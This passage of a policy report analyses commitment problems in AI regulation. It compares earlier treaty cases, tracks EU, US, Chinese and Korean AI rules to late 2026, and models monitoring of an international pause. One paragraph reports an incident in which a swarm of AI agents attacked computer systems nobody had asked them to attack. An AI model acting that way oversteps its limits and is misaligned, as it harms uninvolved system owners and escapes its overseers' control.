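Battaglini and Harstad acknowledge that their statistical evidence is preliminary. Across 151 countries and 31 treaties, the odds that a democracy signed a treaty within five years were about 1.5 to 2.2 times those of other countries. They also looked at carbon dioxide emissions in 143 countries and at seven treaties on cross-border air pollution. When they compared each country with itself over time, each additional treaty was associated with emissions about 16% lower in non-democracies but only 5% lower in democracies. This fits the theory that democracies sign weaker treaties. However, when they compared countries with each other,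 treaties appeared to work better in democracies.

Even the result that fits has other explanations. Democracies might sign treaties that require only what they already plan to do, so signing would change little. The treaties also mainly targeted pollutants such as sulphur, so carbon dioxide is an indirect measure of whether countries complied.

### Inflation and capital taxes

In Rogoff's theory, the fear of a weaker currency restrains inflation. This restraint should be stronger in countries that import more, so if central banks can't commit, more open economies should have lower inflation. David Romer found this pattern in *Openness and Inflation* (1993), except among a few of the richest countries. Inflation there was low regardless of openness, perhaps because those countries had solved their commitment problem in other ways. Cristina Terra later argued that the pattern came mostly from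 heavily indebted countries during the debt crisis of the 1980s.

If Romer is right, exposure to other economies can impose discipline that a government can't impose on itself. That doesn't show that cooperation would raise inflation, as Rogoff's model predicts. To test that prediction, researchers would have to compare inflation before and after central banks began to coordinate, and account for the crises that often prompt coordination.

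Kehoe's theory about capital taxes is difficult to test for a different reason. It predicts that taxes on capital fall as money becomes easier to move, but so does the view that tax competition only starves governments of revenue. The difference is that in Kehoe's model, investment collapses if governments agree to stop competing. A useful test would therefore check whether long-lived investment fell around the time of a tax agreement by more than the agreed tax rate alone could explain.

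### How closely these cases resemble AI

The older fields differ from AI in ways that affect both problems.

| | Tariffs | Carbon emissions | Inflation and capital taxes | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Tokyo Round cuts took up to eight years | Targets lie a decade or more ahead | Interest rates can change within weeks, taxes within a year | New models appear every few months |
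| Countries that matter most | A few large traders | A few large emitters and many small ones | Mostly each country's own government | Two for the leading models, more for others |
| Military value | Low for most goods | Low | Low | High |
| Visibility of breaches | High | High for taxes, lower for emissions | High | Low for secret training or lax enforcement |
| Where harm falls | Mostly at home, partly on foreign exporters | Mostly abroad | Mostly at home | At home for many products, worldwide for the worst risks |

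The tariff evidence is the most encouraging, but tariff cooperation relied on conditions that AI regulation mostly lacks. GATT members could see each other's tariffs and respond in kind. A government can quietly stop enforcing an AI rule without repealing it, and by the time its partners notice, its developers may have a lead that retaliation cannot undo. Exporters also defend trade agreements at home because they want access to foreign markets. An AI safety treaty would have fewer domestic defenders unless it offered members something valuable, such as access to advanced chips.

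Because AI has military value, governments would probably insist on a national security exception in any AI treaty. This exception could work much like GATT's escape clause, under which Staiger and Tabellini found no sign that the American government could commit. If a government could invoke the exception after its firms had fallen behind, those firms would have less reason to prepare for the rule.

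Climate policy is closer to AI policy in where the worst harm falls and in its dependence on elections. But a missed emissions target adds only slightly to a problem that builds over decades, while a single release of a dangerous model could do lasting damage. Battaglini and Harstad's theory would also apply unevenly to a treaty between the United States and China, because an American president might gain votes from a treaty that an opponent would abandon, but China's leaders don't face competitive elections.

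Monetary policy can change even faster than AI, but promises of monetary restraint hold because a country that breaks them is quickly penalised. Investors in data centres can similarly punish a government that raises their taxes, at least before they build. A government that drops a safety test faces no comparable penalty, and the value of its AI companies may even rise.

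## How national AI rules have held up since 2023

Governments have postponed, repealed or rewritten several AI rules since 2023, but have brought others into force on schedule. A government that backs away from a rule may have yielded to firms that were unprepared or had money at stake, or it may have feared foreign competition. It may also have learned that the rule was premature or badly designed, which would be a good reason to change it.

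These causes should produce different patterns of change. A government that learned something should be able to cite evidence it lacked when it made the rule, and should change only the parts that the evidence concerns. A government that yielded to firms is likely to relax rules the firms could have followed, and to do so after they lobbied for the change. If foreign competition was the cause, the change should follow a rival's advance and mainly help the firms that compete with that rival.

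| Rule | Promised start | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | Started on time, with two bans added since |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Started on time |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | August 2026 and August 2027 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US federal reporting on powerful models | January 2024 | Revoked in January 2025 |
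| California's law on frontier models | January 2026 | Started on time |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | February 2026 | Replaced, with a new start in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Started on time, with a grace period on fines |
| China's rules on generative AI | August 2023 | Started on time |
| China's labels for AI-made content | September 2025 | Started on time |

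### The European postponement

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must manage risks, document how their systems work and make human oversight possible. Most had until 2 August 2026 to comply, and makers of products that contain AI, such as lifts and toys, had a year longer.

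A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the Act. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the law requires. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked two standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

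On 3 July 2025, the heads of nearly 50 European companies called for a two-year pause to the EU's AI Act, warning of a threat to Europe's competitiveness in "the global AI race", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Techzine's *EU sticks to AI Act timeline despite pressure from companies* lists the chip-equipment maker ASML, the AI developer Mistral, Airbus and the supermarket chain Carrefour among the campaign's supporters. Carrefour is not competing to build advanced AI, but it may well use high-risk systems.

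The next day, the Commission refused to pause the AI Act. At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there would be "no grace period" and "no pause", because the deadlines were in the law. But RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause if standards were late. When a journalist asked about this, Regnier replied that the standards "will be ready when they will be ready". Firms therefore had reason to doubt his promise as soon as he made it.

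Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed the delay in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. High-risk rules would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. For AI inside products, they would apply 12 months after that confirmation, and by August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, rejected this trigger and made the two latest dates the fixed start dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

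Businesses disagreed over whether to use a trigger or fixed dates. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that lawmakers chose, while the small-business group SME United wanted the start tied to standards. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and they mean companies gain nothing by slowing down the standards committees. But they give firms the longest delay on offer, even if standards arrive early. For most high-risk systems, the trigger would have brought an earlier start only if the Commission had confirmed the tools before June 2027.

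The Council adopted the amendments on 29 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). They took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the old deadline, so a company that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than it needed to.

### Why the EU changed its mind

The official reason is that the rules were premature. In *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers say that late standards, missing guidance and the late creation of national authorities would together have raised compliance costs too much to justify keeping the original date. The April 2025 deadline was missed before the chief executives' letter, so this explanation isn't just an excuse that officials found afterwards.

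The rules that the EU left in place also suggest that it wasn't acting mainly out of fear of losing the AI race. The chief executives had wanted a pause for general-purpose models too, but those rules started in August 2025 as planned. An EU worried mainly about the race would probably have spared the developers of these models, since they compete most directly with American and Chinese rivals. This evidence is weakened, though, by the fact that many of those developers are American, which gave European lawmakers less reason to protect them.

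The same rules also show that a law can take effect without technical standards. The Commission has never requested standards for general-purpose models. It relied instead on a code of practice, although following the code doesn't bring the same legal presumption of compliance. It might have written similar guidance for high-risk systems in time. The delay in setting up national authorities is an even weaker excuse, because that was the job of the member governments, some of which had also called for a pause.

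Other changes had little to do with standards. Since February 2025, the Act had required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI. Lawmakers softened this to a duty to support staff training, citing the burden on smaller firms. This weakened a rule already in force, although an unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, claims that the amendments did not roll back any such rules. The Commission skipped a separate impact assessment, saying its changes were technical, so it published less evidence of what it had learned than lawmakers would normally expect.

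Politicians described the package differently from how the legal text did. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called it a decisive step towards "a more competitive European Union". EU leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, five months before the first standards deadline passed, so concern about competitiveness came before the missed deadline. But the simplification campaign has produced ten packages, including ones on agriculture and chemicals, so it wasn't a response to the AI race in particular.

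The sums don't suggest a race either. The Commission estimated that the later dates would save businesses €68 million to €204 million in administrative costs. Even the higher figure is about 0.2% of private investment in American AI in 2024. The estimate doesn't account for products that companies would have delayed or withheld because of the rules.

Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. If lawmakers had concluded that the requirements were wrong, they would probably have rewritten them. For most high-risk systems they postponed the date instead, which fits a premature rule better than a badly designed one, but could also mean that the government wanted to put off a dispute.

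The delay will leave more systems outside the rules. Providers can keep selling a system that is already on the market when the high-risk rules start, without meeting those rules, unless its design changes significantly. They gain by releasing systems before that date, much as buyers on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain gain by building early, and they now have 16 more months to do so. Developers update AI often, so many of these systems may lose the exemption within a few years.

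Lawmakers tightened other parts of the Act. Bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, have applied since 2 December 2026. The requirement that companies tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot took effect in August 2026, as planned, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

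### American federal orders

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

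Foreign competition was the stated reason for the repeal, but the timing doesn't suggest a response to any rival. In July 2024, the Republican platform had already promised to repeal the order, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day the order was revoked, and American investors became alarmed about it only a week later. A lack of preparation among firms doesn't explain the repeal well either, since the leading developers had voluntarily promised in 2023 to test their models and share information about risks.

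A new government with different aims explains the repeal better. That is still a commitment problem of the kind Harstad and Kessler describe, in which today's government can't bind its successor. An executive order is a particularly weak commitment device because the next president can cancel it with a signature, whereas the EU needed eight months to postpone part of a statute.

By mid-2026 the same administration was moving toward more oversight. On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order also deals with AI and cybersecurity (Greenberg Traurig, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*), so new worries about hacking may explain the shift. If so, the administration learned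 that its earlier approach was too light.

But participation is voluntary, and the order was softer than technology companies and their lobbyists had expected, according to Ehsan's *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (2026). Officials finished the testing framework in August but hadn't released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether a government is following a framework they haven't seen. A separate draft order to create a self-regulatory body for developers of the most advanced models stalled after officials circulated it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

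### California and Colorado

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy lobbying by both sides. He objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. No firm had relied on the bill as law, so the veto broke no promise to industry.

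A year later Newsom signed a successor, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Like the earlier bill, it covers only the largest models, a limit Newsom had criticised, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But it drops the earlier bill's shutdown and audit requirements, which had been a greater burden on developers.

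This suggests that pressure from firms mattered more than Newsom acknowledged in his veto message. A more favourable explanation is that evidence about the risks was still thin, which is why an expert group he appointed after the veto recommended transparency as a first step. Outside audits have since returned in Illinois, where a new law requires them every year.

In May 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by automated systems, to take effect in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it with public reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect, which signaled to companies that it might not last. In August 2025 the legislature postponed it to June 2026. On 14 May 2026 the state repealed the law and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

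Under Colorado's new law, companies must tell people before an automated system helps make an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. Anyone who gets a bad result can ask for a human review. Until 2030, companies have 60 days to correct most violations before facing penalties, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026).

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state redesigned its law to focus on real-world outcomes instead of the technology. The change in substance and the long public debate about the first version's flaws both support this. But redesign alone doesn't explain a correction period that runs until 2030.

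A lawsuit may also have played a part. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the old law in April 2026, a month before the state replaced it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in October. Foreign competition has no obvious role in Colorado, although companies can move to another state much as they can move to another country.

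### Attempts to override state laws

Some opponents of state AI regulation have cited foreign competition as a reason to block it altogether. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House a submission in which it warned of Chinese ambitions and asked for relief from state AI rules. Two months later, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing such rules to a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome rules to win a race with adversaries.

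In this dispute, OpenAI, a domestic company, made its request before the government made its argument about rivals. This order doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the policy, because many in the administration already disliked regulation. But OpenAI would have gained from weaker state laws even if China had no AI industry, so its warning about China is poor evidence that competition was the real cause.

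Congress has since considered shorter or more balanced versions. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that their plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would legally require AI companies to take reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

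In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This bill, too, would override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and would change. Requiring a court's approval would protect developers from a government tempted to tighten rules after they had invested. But it would do nothing to make a reluctant government act against a dangerous model, and would give that government an excuse for not acting.

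None of these proposals had become law by early December. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker in September to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse. States have kept adding rules, and New York's safety law for frontier models is due to start on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker's *Know Your AI Compliance Status*. Congress has so far been too divided to override these state laws.

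### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to adjust. The act, which parliament passed in December 2024, requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage risks in "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so even full enforcement would do little to deter a large developer.

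Suspending the fines is less disruptive than moving the date, because companies still have a legal duty and regulators can start advising them. But companies that expect another extension have little reason to hurry. The official reason is that companies weren't ready, which could be because the law came too early or because they had waited in the hope of leniency.

China made its main concessions while its rules on generative AI were still a draft. The draft, which its internet regulator published in April 2023, would have given providers three months to retrain a model after it produced forbidden content. The final Interim Measures, published in July 2023, dropped that time limit, exempted companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, and added language about encouraging innovation. Pressure from industry and economic ministries and concern about the American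 lead probably all contributed to these changes, but it is impossible to tell from the published texts which mattered most.

The regulator had published only a draft, so companies had no final rule to rely on and the change did little harm to its credibility. The final version took effect on 15 August 2023, a month after publication. Providers of public chatbots that could influence opinion have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Rules on labelling AI-generated content were issued in March 2025 and took effect that September. The EU's comparable duty to mark such content began in August 2026, and providers with systems already on the market had until December.

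A government facing intense competition can therefore keep strict rules. But China's chatbot rules serve the state's own interest in controlling political speech, so the state has little temptation to relax them once companies have invested. In the earlier example of an untested AI product, the government's threat to block release was likewise credible without a commitment device when the government itself considered the harm large enough. China's record on political content is therefore weak evidence of whether it would keep a costly rule on a risk such as loss of control.

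China's State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of its 2025 plan.

### What firms expected

Bertuzzi found in January 2026 that companies in Europe had cut back on compliance before the delay became law. They may have done so because they expected the delay, or because they had no standards to follow. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing spending on duties that needed the missing standards with spending on duties that didn't, such as staff training.

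Lobbying gives clearer evidence, because companies would be unlikely to campaign for a delay they thought impossible. European chief executives asked for a delay 13 months before the deadline for high-risk systems. In Colorado, tech, banking and other business groups were still asking for more time in October 2026, after two postponements, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

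The Colorado companies didn't trust leniency either. The state attorney general had said that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this statement doesn't bind later decisions. The Chamber wanted a commitment device to keep the attorney general from tightening enforcement later. It asked for at least twelve months after the final rules or, if the attorney general lacked the power to grant that, for the leniency to be written into the rules.

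Meta and Apple held back AI features from Europe, which suggests they did not expect European rules to collapse. However, their disputes mostly concerned data protection and competition law, under which regulators have already imposed large fines. Companies can also withhold products to put pressure on regulators.

Stock markets are harder to interpret. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in value within days of the American midterm elections in November 2026, which gave Democrats both chambers of Congress from January. If investors expected stricter rules, they had not fully believed that the government would keep regulation light, or had at least expected it to do so for longer. But *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reports that investors were also worried about financing,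 returns on AI spending and slower construction of data centres, so the fall can't show how much they cared about safety rules.

Firms' expectations make it particularly hard to tell whether a rule was delayed because it was premature or because the government gave in. If companies expected a delay and so sent fewer experts to the standards committees, the standards were late partly because of their doubts about the deadline.

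Colorado's third start date, 1 January 2027, will be the next test. The EU's start date in December 2027 should be more informative. If lawmakers postpone the EU rules again even though the standards are ready, missing standards can't be the reason. If the standards are late again, the reason for another delay would remain unclear.

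## Attempts at agreement between states

Governments also negotiated with each other while rewriting their own AI rules. Between the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and December 2026, they signed many statements about the dangers of AI but took on very few obligations that another country could hold them to.

### Declarations and obligations

| Agreement | Who agreed | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
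| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024 | Mainly European countries, also the United States | Binds states that ratify, once five have done so |
| US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | None |
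| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | None |
| UN resolution on AI governance, August 2025 | General Assembly | Creates a scientific panel and a regular dialogue |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None |
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | A promise to talk and to open a channel for incidents |

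The Seoul statement shows how easily governments can let a declaration lapse. Ministers said they would work out shared thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none, and nobody could penalise them. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that the lack of thresholds was a loss, because players cooperated far more reliably when they knew the threshold for danger.

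The Council of Europe convention creates obligations, but they have little to do with racing. Its parties must make sure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and they can choose how to cover private companies.

At the United Nations, the new panel of 40 experts summarises evidence without recommending policies. The General Assembly scheduled the first two meetings of the accompanying dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, doubt that this process can constrain anybody. They write that the UN generally can't override sovereign states on technology and lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with it. The panel's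 evidence might still matter by bringing governments' estimates of harm closer together, since those estimates partly determine whether two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. But the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so its government may not give the findings much weight.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, after which both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as well as a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

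*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", a name Trump prefers to "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The leaders seemed to disagree about the danger. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

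On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. In September, the two governments had announced a channel for talks, with no limit on what either may build. Such a channel could help in a stag hunt, where each side mainly needs assurance about the other, but it helps much less in a prisoner's dilemma.

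The incident channel also depends on domestic reporting rules, because a government can't warn its rival about an accident that its own companies have kept secret. California requires large developers to report serious incidents, but the federal testing scheme of June 2026 is voluntary.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

Less than two weeks before Xi's visit, several heads of American AI companies had called for limits on their own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to help build its successors faster, and because a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt in that incident, which involved OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

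The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic made the first promise alone, and it was the only one that didn't depend on rivals. The second depends on the other companies, and the third on China. The second also depends on governments, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

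Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the proposal within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". This was a fair test of sincerity, but a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, similarly point out that each company could slow its own progress at any time, but competition drives them on, so the companies' proposals rely on mutual action and some regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

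Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, because unrestrained Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Sacks has put the American lead at six to nine months. On those figures, at least some of the time Amodei wants, and perhaps most of it, depends on China slowing down too.

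Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine). *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reported that policymakers elsewhere gave Amodei's proposal a mixed reception. China's government agreed to talk, but Berkowitz saw no comparable wish to slow down there.

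By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed legislation that would add risk assessments, audits and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, and wants the United States to negotiate with China while keeping its export controls.

### China's draft export controls

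A government can also affect AI abroad without anybody's agreement. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but still lets foreigners use Chinese AI through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

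The effects abroad could be good or bad. If the controls kept a dangerous model from spreading, other countries would be safer without having contributed. But Wilkinson and colleagues point out that most developing countries depend on the United States or China for advanced AI. The Chinese government can tighten the list after a foreign company has built its products on a Chinese model and can't recover its investment. Both problems then favour tightening, because much of the loss falls on foreigners who have already committed themselves. The draft restrains Chinese exporters but not the Chinese government, which can grant or refuse licences as it likes.

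### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that serious international rules may become possible only after an AI disaster. The United States sees no reason to accept international limits on an industry that it could regulate at home if it wished. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. They think a crisis might change these positions, though better summits won't, because a crisis would give states more to lose by not acting and would weaken those who block agreement.

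The Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. One proposal is for governments to prepare for an AI crisis in advance by drafting treaties, agreeing on which risks are unacceptable, and giving their AI safety institutes emergency powers with defined triggers.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made the United States and the Soviet Union willing to sign agreements, but they accepted only limits that each could check from outside the other's territory. They set up a hotline in June 1963, and in August they joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. Governments that hadn't worked out how to verify AI limits would probably face the same difficulty after an AI disaster.

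States sometimes reach agreement without a disaster. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, before most of the predicted harm had occurred. The incident that alarmed Amodei did little damage, but it helped prompt his proposal. Some AI disasters might leave nothing to negotiate about, or lead each side to blame the other. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

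### The time available to answer a breach

During the pause that Gan models, growing computing power leaves each side less and less time to respond to a breach. The follower advances by doing its own research and by absorbing knowledge from the leader. In the illustrative scenario, this absorption closes about a tenth of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The absorption slows as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

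This lets democracies stop for somewhat longer than Amodei's limit implies, since a leader could stop for longer than its lead. But the leader would have no lead left at the end of the 12 months.

To find out when the shrinking time ruins the agreement, Gan assigns payoffs to each outcome:

- If both countries comply, each gets 2.5, before the cost of monitoring.
- A country that advances in secret and escapes timely detection gets 3.2, while the country that kept waiting gets 0.6.
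- If a country discovers the breach in time, it restarts its own programme, and both get the 1.0 of an open race.

To deter cheating, the chance of timely detection must therefore be at least 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors must search more intensively to keep the chance at 32%. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it won't accept a monitoring burden greater than that.

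| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at the 18.9-month limit. The agreement would last only 10.9 months if either the leader needed two months to restart after discovering a breach or computing power doubled every three months instead of every six.

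Even when this monitoring is enough to deter cheating, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed with its secret programme 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for.

The threat to restart must also be credible, and Gan's risk estimates cast doubt on it. In the physical part of the model, an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A government that believed this would rather let its rival get ahead than restart the race, so it couldn't deter a breach. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. With monitoring at its original cost, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Gan doesn't explain how the countries would maintain the pause for the first six months.

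Domestic rules can backfire too. Gan finds that if the follower races, a cap on the leader's monthly risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the race, when both countries' systems are most dangerous. Holding capability research to 5% of computing power throughout, with 25% for safety, lowers the chance to 41%. These figures apply only if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Otherwise, the chance is 99% with or without the cap and 86% with the fixed shares.

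Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't solve for the behaviour of domestic laboratories and governments together. It treats each country as a single player whose computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever happens. In practice, companies decide how many chips to buy based partly on how long they expect the pause to last. If they doubted their government's promise to maintain the pause, they might keep buying chips to prepare for an early restart. Those chips would leave less time to respond to a breach, which would help end the pause early. A treaty that relies on monitoring between governments may therefore also need a promise that companies believe, or a limit on chips.

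### Verification in hardware

The AI Futures Project has proposed Plan A, a five-year pause that relies largely on inspection. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited facilities.

Other proposals would build the checks into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips in tamper-resistant enclosures, each with a secure processor that monitors how the chip is used. In one version the processor only reports on compliance, while in the other it enforces agreed rules, which governments change through cryptographically signed updates.

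Chips that report on their own use could ease the Chinese objection to inspections, because a processor might confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. They would also lower the cost of monitoring, one of the figures that most affect how long Gan's pause can last.

Chips that enforce rules would also be a commitment device. If every update needed signatures from both the US and Chinese governments, a new president couldn't relax the limit by issuing an order. But the two governments would also need each other's consent to correct a bad rule. And because each state physically controls the chips on its own territory, it could try to break open their enclosures. Existing chips lack these features, so an agreement would have to account for them in some other way. The technology would need years of testing before either government could trust it with national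 security.

### A credible promise of restraint

Verification concerns what a country builds, but a rival may also fear what the country will do with a powerful system. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could promise not to use advanced AI to threaten another state's survival, which the paper calls "trampling". Without such a promise, a frightened rival might attack first or develop its own AI more recklessly.

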